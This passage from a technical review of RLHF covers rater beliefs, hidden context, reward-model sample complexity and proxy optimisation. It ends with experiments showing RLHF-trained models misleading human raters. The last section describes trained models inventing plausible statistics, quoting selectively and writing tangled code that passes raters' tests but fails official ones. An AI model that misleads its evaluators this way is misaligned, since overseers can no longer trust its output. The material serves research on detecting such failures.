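and nothing more. The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy this equation. So do 0.7 and 0.7, which would describe a rater who doesn't mind false citations, and so do 0.67 and 1, which would describe one who prefers them. If half of the policy's citations are false, its confident answers are worth −0.5 on average under the first pair of values, 0.7 under the second and 0.83 under the third. The designer can't tell whether the policy should answer confidently, despite knowing both the rater's belief and the true error rate.

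A correction that picks the wrong solution can do more damage than no correction. Standard RLHF gives the user confident answers worth −0.5 on average. A learner that selected the solution 0.67 and 1 would train the policy to produce false citations, which are worth −2 each. Lang and colleagues construct their own example of this.

A second belief about the same text would remove the ambiguity. Once the rater's belief has dropped to 0.5, they value the confident answer at −0.5, which gives the designer another equation, $0.5\,g_{\text{sound}}+0.5\,g_{\text{false}}=-0.5$. The only solution to both equations is $g_{\text{sound}}=1$ and $g_{\text{false}}=-2$. The change of belief that spoils an ordinary reward model would therefore supply the missing information, provided the designer had recorded both beliefs and the rater's values had not changed.

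Requiring returns to be sums of state rewards can also make the inference possible when it would otherwise fail. In the NumPy example, the agent can try to install NumPy without Python, which fails visibly. Comparing that failure with a failure after installing Python gives the value of Python alone, which is the return of not attempting NumPy. The trusting rater, who gives a silent success a probability of 0.9, values a log that mentions only Python at 4.5 points more than Python alone, and 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. The distrustful rater, who gives it a probability of 0.1, values the log at 0.5 points more, and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Under standard RLHF, these two raters train the agent to do different wrong things, but the corrected calculation recovers the same true value from both.

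The CUDA example has no such detour. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, and no episode with a different log contains either kind of success. A reward function can therefore give any amount of extra reward for succeeding with errors discarded and still fit the comparisons, as long as it gives correspondingly less for succeeding without discarding them.

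### The correction with a simulated rater

To test the correction, Lang and colleagues built the rater's belief matrix into the loss function and repeated their simulated-rater experiment on both installation examples.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, rater gives a hidden failure 0.5 | Installs, discards errors | Installs, discards errors | Installs, logs errors |
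| CUDA, 10% chance of success, rater gives a hidden failure 0.9 | Installs, logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, rater gives a silent success 0.9 | Stops after Python | Installs with default logging | Installs with default logging |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, rater gives a silent success 0.1 | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with default logging | Installs with default logging |

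Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of four settings, and standard RLHF found it in none. Belief-aware learning failed in the fourth because the comparisons left some of the reward ambiguous. When success and failure are equally likely, an otherwise correct reward model will favor discarding errors if it scores a success with errors discarded just over one point higher than a success with errors left visible. The comparisons cannot rule out such a score.

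The second setting has the same kind of ambiguity, so the comparisons didn't guarantee the right answer there either, and the paper attributes the success to luck. All ten training runs in each setting produced the same policy, so the luck was in which solution the fitting procedure tends to reach, not in random variation between runs. A designer couldn't rely on the procedure to reach the right solution in a new task.

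The corrected policies also look worse to the rater. In the second setting, the agent rightly stops after the drivers, but the suspicious rater underrates it by 5.4 points on average. If the correction were judged by which agent this rater preferred, it would appear to have failed.

### How well the designer must know the beliefs

The experiment gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs, which no real designer knows. However, Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief matrix causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. This limits the regret, which is the true value lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one.

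But the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose the designer of the NumPy agent overestimates the rater's distrust by five percentage points. With the trusting rater, the designer divides 4.5 by 0.85 and values a silent success at 5.3 instead of 5. With the distrustful rater, the designer divides 0.5 by 0.05 and gets 10, twice the true value. The correction is most sensitive to this error when the rater gives little credence to what actually happened, which is also when the ratings need the most correction.

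Raters' choices alone don't reveal their beliefs. A rater who trusts the citation at 0.9 and values a false one at −2 assigns the confident answer a value of 0.7. So does a rater who trusts it at 0.5 and values a false one at 0.4. Both make the same choices, so only outside information about their beliefs could distinguish the trusting rater from the indifferent one. Lang and colleagues mention learning a model of the beliefs, but they also suggest ways to avoid needing one, such as mixing in some expensive comparisons by raters who see everything and so don't have to guess.

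### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Patrick Forré, develops the earlier suggestion to model beliefs about relevant features instead of whole states. Each episode has a true strength for every feature, such as how scary a story is. A rater who sees the episode forms a belief about each strength, which may be wrong. The return is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature. The rater's judgement is the same sum with the believed strengths.

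In one of their examples, code has four relevant features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater believes none of the four is vulnerable, we can't infer from the scores how much the rater minds vulnerabilities. A reward function that assigns positive reward to vulnerabilities fits the scores as well as the true one does.

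If the rater also scores a fifth piece and notices its vulnerability, the five scores determine the value of all four features. The flaw the rater missed in the earlier piece no longer matters, because the designer attributes that score to the safe code the rater thought they were reading. Raters therefore need to catch at least one flaw of each kind, rather than every flaw, and the designer needs to know which ones they caught.

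Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the true features of any possible episode equal a weighted sum of the features the rater believes they saw in the episodes shown. Prior knowledge about the rater's values can also make up for missing observations. In a small grid world inspired by OpenAI's robot hand, a rater watches a hand press a button but sees the scene only from below, so positions that differ only in height look the same. Without further assumptions, a reward function could favour pressing in one position and penalise pressing in its mirror image, and the rater's feedback would not reveal this. If the designer assumes that the rater doesn't care about the scene's orientation, the feedback determines the return.

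Designers also don't know which features a rater thinks in. Lang and Forré show that designers can use a substitute model if it "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every pairing of true returns and rater judgements that the true model can. A substitute does this when a linear function translates its features into the rater's, for both their true strengths and the strengths the rater believes they have. If the substitute is also complete, the designer can infer the return from it without finding the true model. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the rater's but harder to make complete, because its ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's and it may therefore need more varied feedback.

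They propose building such a substitute from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The substitute would represent both the true features and the rater's beliefs about them. The designer would find weights that reproduce the rater's feedback when applied to the believed features, then apply the same weights to the true ones. The idea draws on research with sparse autoencoders, networks that map a language model's internal activity linearly to features people can interpret.

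The proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it. It needs a foundation model that represents both what a particular rater would believe about a long answer and what is true of it. Representing what is true seems harder in the legal example, because the model would have to register whether the court case exists, which the rater couldn't check. The theory also assumes that the value of a response is a sum over features. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since "contains at least one false citation" can be a feature, but someone has to make sure the model can represent it. The only experiments on correcting for beliefs in either paper use the simulated rater from the installation examples.

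### When the learner doesn't know what the raters know

The rater can lack information about the response, and the learner can also lack information about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income, mood or instructions. Whether the rater has looked up a citation in the response is also hidden context.

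They prove that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response drawn at random. This happens because the scores that minimize the loss predict the same total number of wins for each response as it had in the data (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores), so responses with more wins get higher scores. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and scores free to take any value.

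Suppose the citation in the confident answer is false, and 40% of raters have checked it while 60% have not. Each rater always picks the response they think is better. The table also includes a clumsily worded version of the cautious answer, which everyone likes slightly less than the original.

| Response | Value to unchecked raters (60%) | Value to checked raters (40%) | Average value | Wins, first two responses only | Wins, all three responses |
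|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, false citation | 0.7 | −2 | −0.38 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 70% |
| Cautious, clumsy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 20% |

If the data contain only the first two responses, the confident answer gets the higher score despite its far lower average value, because a checked rater's strong objection counts no more than an unchecked rater's mild preference. Adding the clumsy version reverses the order, even though nobody's opinion of the first two answers has changed, because the cautious answer beats it every time and the confident answer beats it only 60% of the time. The learned ranking of two texts can thus depend on which other texts are in the dataset, which would not happen with a stable utility function.

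Borda count also rewards misreporting. If the unchecked raters claimed to prefer the clumsy version to the original, the cautious answer's share would fall to 40% and the confident answer would come first again.

No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such choices, because different values can produce the same choices. If the raters who checked valued the false citation at 0.4 instead of −2, their choices in the two-response case would stay the same, but the confident answer's average value would be 0.58, above the cautious answer's. With the clumsy cautious answer included, they would still prefer both cautious answers to the confident one whenever the clumsy one was worth more than 0.4 to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general impossibility, which resembles Whitfill and Slocum's result about picking the best model.

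Whether the missing information can be corrected for depends on how hidden context affects raters' choices. If raters chose with Bradley–Terry noise, as in the theory of partial observation, the strength of the checked raters' feelings would affect how often they chose each answer, and the confident answer would win only 36% of comparisons with the cautious one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches average value when hidden context shifts every response's value by independent random amounts from the same reasonably behaved distribution. Carelessness might shift values this way, but a missing fact affects only the answers that depend on it.

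Their example concerns a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback would make the chatbot mention the grant less, which would badly harm the minority who need it. Averaging utilities would protect that minority, although they note that it could also give people with extreme preferences too much influence. The citation case differs because the raters who didn't check the citation are mistaken about it, whereas both groups of students are right about their own interests. The right value of the false answer is −2, and neither a Borda count nor an average gives it. To obtain it, the developer would have to record who had checked and give the other judgements little or no weight.

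### Learning a distribution of scores

When nobody has recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should at least show where it matters. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible values instead of one score. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for a normal distribution, and models the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ as

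$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. In both, the spread stands for disagreement caused by hidden context, so it can remain however much data the developer collects.

They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The combined data given to the reward model have no label for which question a rater was answering. They measured $r^2$, the share of variation in value that the response itself explains. For the normal version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions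 had their lowest $r^2$ on the combined data, but the normal version's 0.53 there matched the other version's result on harmlessness alone. The number is therefore useful for comparing datasets but not as an absolute test of whether a dataset mixes questions.

They also used pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. Scoring each response by the average of its learned distribution was worse, at 31% for the version that uses a normal distribution and 32% for the other. Scoring by a value near the bottom of the distribution (the 1st percentile) cut these rates to 20% and 13%, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. These figures show only how reward models rank prepared pairs, because the experiment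 didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

In the citation example, the same caution would favour the cautious answer if the model had learned that some raters thought the confident one was terrible. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the learned distributions are accurate, and their impossibility result means that comparisons alone can't always show how strongly raters who checked the citation disliked the confident answer. The method also needs raters to disagree. If no rater had looked up the court case, all of them would prefer the confident answer, and the model would give it a high score with nothing in the data to indicate uncertainty.

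## Theory: the size of the response space and the limits of comparison data

Even if every rater looked up every citation and knew every other relevant fact, the designer would still have to infer the values of all possible responses from comparisons of a few of them. People often attribute this difficulty to "high dimensionality", which can refer to the number of possible texts, the number of coordinates a model uses to represent a text, or the number of qualities people care about.

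The number of possible texts is by far the largest of these. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write $50{,}000^{500}$, or about $10^{2349}$, different responses of 500 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish that no trained policy would write. If the model has one bit of real choice per token, as though it picked between two equally good continuations each time, $2^{500}$ or about $10^{150}$ responses remain. Even a billion rated pairs, far more than Whitfill and Slocum's 25,000 or so, would cover a fraction of these responses close to zero.

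However, the number of possible responses doesn't by itself show that learning must fail. There are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and neural networks learn to read handwritten digits at that size from tens of thousands of examples. They can do this because images that look alike usually show the same digit. A reward model also has to generalise from the texts in its comparison data to similar texts.

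How hard this is depends partly on how the model represents a text. A language model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, often several thousand (4,096 is common), and the reward model's added layer turns that list into a score. Each number is a coordinate, so the added layer treats two texts as similar if their coordinates are close.

The qualities people care about are probably far fewer: accuracy, tone, length and perhaps some dozens of others. Even a few qualities can be hard to identify from the text, though. For example, "cites only real cases" is a single quality, but no simple rule can determine from a response's words whether it has that quality.

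### How much data a smooth function needs

For this kind of problem, statisticians study how quickly the error falls as the dataset grows when the learner can assume only that the score is a smooth function of $d$ coordinates. The smoothness $\beta$ is roughly the number of derivatives that stay within fixed limits. With $\beta=2$, for example, the score has a slope everywhere and the slope can't change too abruptly.

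Without further assumptions about the function, a learner can only estimate a text's value from nearby texts, so it needs examples in every region of the space. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Cutting the range of each of $d$ coordinates in half produces $2^d$ regions, which is 1,024 for 10 coordinates and about $10^{30}$ for 100.

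Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning*, give a rate for predicting the difference between two items' numerical scores. They show that a suitably built neural network trained on $n$ scored items has a squared error that shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, at least as fast as

$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}$$

This rate matches a known lower bound for predicting the scores of single items, so no method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of the given smoothness.

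RLHF has choices instead of numerical scores, but this doesn't necessarily make the rate worse. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, study comparisons among $n$ objects, such as tennis players. Each object has a utility of its own, to which the model adds a smooth function of $d$ circumstances, such as the player's age. With $N$ comparisons, the error (this time not squared) is of order

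$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}$$

Squaring the first term gives the classical rate again. The second term arises because each object can have a utility unrelated to its circumstances, and it becomes small only when comparisons far outnumber objects. Collecting that many comparisons is feasible for a few hundred tennis players but not for $10^{150}$ responses, so a reward model can work only if a response's value depends on features it shares with other responses.

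The analysis closest to ordinary RLHF is *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025). They fit a neural network to comparisons by maximum likelihood, under a class of choice models that includes Bradley–Terry, and bound the squared error by a term of order $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. This is the square root of the classical rate, so it falls more slowly as $N$ grows.

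Under the classical rate, halving the squared error takes $2^{1+d/(2\beta)}$ times as much data. Halving the guaranteed error under the reward-model bound multiplies the data needed by the square of that factor. The table gives both factors for $\beta=2$, ignoring logarithmic terms.

| Coordinates, d | Data needed to halve the error, classical rate | Data needed to halve the guaranteed error, bound for reward models |
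|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 times as much | 128 times as much |
| 100 | 67 million times | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 4,096 | about 4 × 10³⁰⁸ times | about 10⁶¹⁷ times |

These figures depend heavily on how little the learner is allowed to assume. If they described real reward models with 4,096 coordinates, collecting more comparisons would be pointless. But if $\beta$ were half of $d$, the classical rate would be $n^{-1/2}$, and halving the error would take four times as much data, whatever the dimension.

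A linear score is easier still to learn. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, as when developers freeze the language model and train only the added layer. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the weights is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Doubling the data therefore halves the squared error at any dimension, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $d$ instead of exponentially. With 4,096 features and 25,000 comparisons, $d/n$ is about 0.16, which is far from negligible, but a larger dataset could reduce it.

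### What the bounds prove

The bound for reward models is an upper bound on the error. It improves slowly, but the error itself may fall faster, so the second column of figures can't show that comparisons are insufficient.

The classical rate is better evidence of difficulty because it has a matching lower bound. However, that bound shows only that a method which assumes nothing beyond smoothness will do badly on the hardest function in a class, and nobody has shown that human preferences resemble that function. OpenAI's simulated agent learned its backflip from about 900 judgements, so some preferences are much easier to learn than the worst case.

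Luo, Ge and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 input coordinates and 16,384 training comparisons, and networks of many different sizes came close to the lowest regret they observed. Regret here is averaged over prompts and assumes that the response the learned model scores highest is always picked. But in the main experiments the reward is the sine of a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it depends on them only through that sum. The result is therefore only weak evidence about rewards that vary in ten independent ways.

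Their theorem also fits open-ended writing poorly. It assumes a fixed set of possible responses for every prompt (two in the simulations), and the bound grows with the square root of the set's size.

The menu has to be small because of the theorem's coverage condition. We can draw each response as a dot, with a line between any two that raters have compared. If the drawing falls into separate pieces, we can't use the comparisons to rank responses in one piece against those in another. The condition requires the drawing to be connected, and by more than a few weak links. Since 25,000 comparisons can connect at most 25,001 dots, no realistic dataset could meet the condition for $10^{150}$ responses. Real reward models avoid this problem by treating similar responses alike, but then any guarantee depends on an assumption about which responses are similar.

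A further condition concerns how clearly raters prefer the best response. For each alternative to it, the theorem looks at how far the best response's win probability exceeds one half. It requires the share of prompts on which this excess is at most $t$ to be no more than

$$c\,t^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the preferences are. Clear preferences help because an error in the scores does no harm unless it puts a worse response first, and a wide gap makes that less likely. The regret is then at most a constant times the squared error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, halving the squared error roughly halves the guaranteed regret. Without any margin condition the power is one third, and the squared error has to fall to an eighth. For the ten-coordinate case in the table, that would raise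 the factor from 128 to about 2 million.

Long responses can't literally satisfy the margin condition. The best 500-token answer has near-copies that differ by a comma, and raters would choose between them almost at random. The faster rate therefore doesn't strictly apply, though picking a near-copy does almost no harm.

The same paper recommends careful curation and suggests that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. In its second simulation, regret rose as the researchers increased the share of comparisons with a win probability close to one half from 10% to 80%. Filtering makes sense if ambiguity comes from carelessness. But if 40% of raters have checked a false citation and 60% haven't, the 60–40 split also looks ambiguous, and a developer who discarded such pairs would lose the judgements of the only raters who knew the citation was false. If no rater checks, clear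 preferences only make the reward model learn the wrong ranking faster.

### Low intrinsic dimension

The usual reply to the curse of dimensionality is that texts don't vary in 4,096 independent ways. A point on a thread in a room has three coordinates, but one number, its distance along the thread, is enough to locate it. Similarly, the representations of sensible responses may lie on a surface with far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Researchers call the number of dimensions of this surface the intrinsic dimension.

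Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a neural network can take advantage of such structure without the designer having to find it first. They assume that the reward has the form

$$r(x,y)=f\big(\psi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\psi$ reduces a prompt and response to $\tilde d$ features, $f$ turns the features into a score, and both are smooth. The mean squared error is then of order

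$$K^{-\frac{2\tilde\alpha}{2\tilde\alpha+2\tilde d}}$$

for $K$ comparisons and smoothness $\tilde\alpha$, up to logarithms. With $\tilde\alpha=2$ and ten features, halving this bound takes 64 times as much data. That is a lot, but it doesn't depend on whether the model records texts with 100 coordinates or 4,096.

How much this helps depends on $\tilde d$, which Li, Ji and colleagues assume to be small and do not measure. At $\tilde d=100$ the factor would be about $2\times10^{15}$. They cite earlier studies that learned preferences from relatively small datasets as evidence that the reward has few underlying features, then use the theorem to explain why small datasets suffice. This is circular unless someone measures the dimension separately, and small datasets could also suffice for other reasons, such as a reward that is close to linear.

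They also cite findings that pretrained language models have low intrinsic dimension. These findings are encouraging, but they concern fine-tuning, where the dimension is the number of directions in which training has to adjust a model's parameters. In the theorem, the dimension is the number of features that determine a response's value, and the two numbers could be very different.

When facts matter, the assumption that value is a smooth function of the coordinates is at least as doubtful as the assumption about dimension. Two copies of a legal memo might differ by one digit in a case number, so that one cites a real case and the other doesn't. Unless the language model has information about the case, it will probably give both memos nearly the same coordinates. But in the earlier example, the memo with the real citation is worth 1 and the other is worth −2. The true value jumps between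 neighbouring points, so theorems that assume smoothness don't apply. A representation that separated real citations from false ones would solve the problem, but it would have to contain the fact that the rater lacked.

A rater who checks nothing values both memos at 0.7, which makes the target smooth again. So hidden information can make a reward easier to learn but wrong. If reward models do well with small datasets, it may be because few dimensions determine what people value, or because few determine how convincing a text looks. We can't tell which by measuring agreement with raters who haven't checked the facts.

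### Small average error, large regret

A reward model can be dangerous to optimise even when its average error is very small, because that average is taken over the responses in the dataset, whereas a trained policy favours the responses that score highest.

Suppose that 9,999 in every 10,000 responses from the starting model are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one is an unusual kind of response, such as a memo padded with invented docket numbers, which is worth −2 but which the reward model scores 3. The mean squared error is $5^2/10{,}000=0.0025$, which would look excellent on any test drawn from the same responses. But a policy that always picks the highest score writes the unusual kind every time and loses 2.5 points per response. If the unusual kind were a hundred times rarer, the error would be a hundred times smaller, but this policy would do just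 as badly.

How much the KL penalty limits the damage depends on its strength $\beta$ (unrelated to the smoothness above). The exact formula for the best policy under this penalty lets us calculate how often that policy produces the odd kind of response.

| Penalty strength β | Share of odd responses after training | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.46 |
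| 0.25 | 69% | −1.22 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

Halving the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25 makes a minor fault the policy's usual behaviour, although the reward model and its test error stay the same.

In their proof, Li, Ji and colleagues bound the reward model's error in valuing a policy by multiplying its root mean squared error on the rated responses by a factor that measures how far the policy's responses differ from them. For the policy that always writes the odd kind, the factor can be as large as $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. The root mean squared error is 0.05, so the reward model could misjudge this policy's value by up to 5 points. Its actual error is that large, because it scores the policy at 3 instead of −2. The factor would be smaller if the network couldn't make such an isolated error, because it depends only on differences that the network's class of functions can detect. Sensible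 limits on the network can therefore reduce the risk, but they can't remove it if whole regions of text went unrated.

The responses that raters compare may also leave some features untested. Suppose responses differ in length and in their number of false citations, but the two responses in every rated pair contain the same number of false citations. We can then estimate from the comparisons how much raters value length, but not how they value false citations, however many pairs there are. The $\sqrt{d/n}$ result of Zhu and colleagues measures error only along the directions in which the compared responses differed, so a reward model could satisfy it and still assign any value to false citations.

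They also construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy that is best according to the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons $n > 1$. In the same case, the loss of a more cautious method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This method considers a range of reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well, scores each policy by the one least favorable to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. This keeps it from favoring responses that score well only because there is little evidence about them.

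Pessimism also requires coverage, but less of it. The comparisons must cover the responses of the best policy, or of another policy good enough to aim for, but not every bad response. However, the method may pass over an excellent response because raters have seen nothing like it.

The method isn't directly practical for a whole neural network, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for moving away from the starting model have a similar effect. The effects are most similar when raters compared samples from the starting model. If the comparisons came from an older model, or covered only short answers, the policy could stay close to the starting model and still produce responses unlike any that raters had judged.

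Neither remedy corrects raters' mistakes. When a high score rests on many mistaken judgements, the data still support it well, so pessimism barely changes it.

Developers can also choose comparisons to fill the gaps. The linear theory suggests asking raters about pairs whose feature differences are least covered by past data. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also helps fill the gaps, and would probably expose the padded memo quickly if raters could see what was wrong with it.

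### Leaving out what people value

A score can measure some qualities perfectly and still be a bad target because it ignores others. Raters can't directly reward a quality they can't check, and they are likely to miss more qualities when there are more that matter. Hidden information and high dimensionality therefore combine to leave important qualities out of the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when such a score is optimised.

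In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. An agent changes the world to increase a proxy, a substitute measure that rises with $J$ of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

They prove in their first theorem that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could give up a little of it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes. This happens even if the proxy doesn't penalise the omitted attributes.

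The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The figures below are calculated for one simple path, with no attribute allowed below zero.

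| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy keeps rising, while utility rises to a maximum and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their own simulation, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall when optimising against real reward models. For a legal memo, we could replace revenue and engagement with readability and apparent thoroughness, and the other two attributes with accuracy and candour about uncertainty.

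Omitting more attributes makes the final state worse. Under the same constraint, if all $L$ attributes are equally important, optimising the sum of $J$ of them achieves $\sqrt{J/L}$ of the best possible utility. This is 71% when the proxy includes two of four attributes, but only 22% when it includes five of a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to a reward that a designer builds from a short list of named qualities.

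The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like. For any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact, which here means that every attribute is bounded within the set. Gains elsewhere then can't make up for an unlimited loss in one attribute. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility down to any given level or below. If the condition fails, there is some proxy that the agent can keep optimising without this guaranteed loss.

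For example, suppose utility is the sum of the attributes and the constraint limits that sum to 100. Each unit of accuracy given up then allows one more unit of readability, so utility stays the same however far the exchange goes. The guarantee of disaster therefore depends on trade-offs getting worse as they become more extreme. This seems realistic for a memo, since no amount of polish makes up for advice that loses the case.

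A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) took its result to be, roughly, that an optimal agent will perform arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. This is a useful approximation, but it omits the condition on trade-offs. In the example with plain sums, some feasible states are arbitrarily bad, but an agent that makes even exchanges never reaches them.

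It is less clear whether the theorem describes language models. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) was favourable overall but recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. For RLHF, the most doubtful assumption is that the resource limit binds. A policy that starts well below the limit can become both more readable and more accurate, and training may improve both for some time. Readability and accuracy compete when, for example, a response has a fixed length, or when raters prefer an answer that sounds certain to one with an honest caveat.

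Raters also take some account of accuracy by rewarding signs of it, such as precise citations and a careful tone. These signs may track accuracy well in the responses raters see first. The theorem becomes relevant once the policy can produce the signs more easily than it can produce accuracy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes improve if the reward can refer to the whole state, including attributes the designer hasn't learned to value, or if the person can revise the proxy as optimisation proceeds. A reward that refers to the whole state could penalise large changes to anything the proxy leaves out. In the table, the person could stop the system partway, or switch the proxy to diversity and well-being once these had fallen to 5. Both remedies require a person or an instrument to detect the fall. For a long response, that means checking at least some of what the original raters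 couldn't.

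## Experiments on what raters can check in a long response

A rater can miss an error in a long answer because they can't access the information that would reveal it, or because they don't have enough time to find it. The theory treats these cases alike because the rater relies on a belief in both. They are different problems for a developer, who can pay for more of a rater's time but may not be able to buy a fact that the rater has no means of finding. Experiments with real people involve both problems, in varying proportions.

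### Judging against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models by standard RLHF methods and asked people to judge output from before and after training. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could count the raters' mistakes.

In the reading task, each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset and has two possible answers. The model picks one and argues for it. The correct answer is the one that three to five people settled on without a time limit, and the other is the wrong answer that got the most votes. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of coding puzzles. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, of which there are 34 on average.

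The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. The first had learned from about 8,500 judgements of similar arguments, made by people told to do their best and given no time limit. The second had learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. There was no large set of human judgements for programming, so the researchers used simple tests as a substitute. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

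In the reading task, the raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs. Raters had three minutes per argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, during which they could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, never judged the same question twice and didn't know which model had produced the output.

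| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so its result can't be explained by the trained model failing on harder questions. The pattern resembles what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, where approval rises because raters overestimate the responses more.

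In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance. If we assume correctness was unchanged, the extra errors with the Chatbot Arena reward and in programming were all wrong outputs that raters accepted. Under the same assumption, about 5 of the 16 extra points of error in the first column came from right answers that raters rejected.

Raters also became more confident in wrong answers. On the reading task, they more often judged a wrong argument correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure", so these percentages aren't true probabilities.

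The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three set-ups, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. The raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both reading models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

On the reading task, the original model often argued for one answer and drifted into defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. The trained model argued consistently, invented plausible statistics and quoted the passage selectively. On the programming task, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed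 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the rater wrote.

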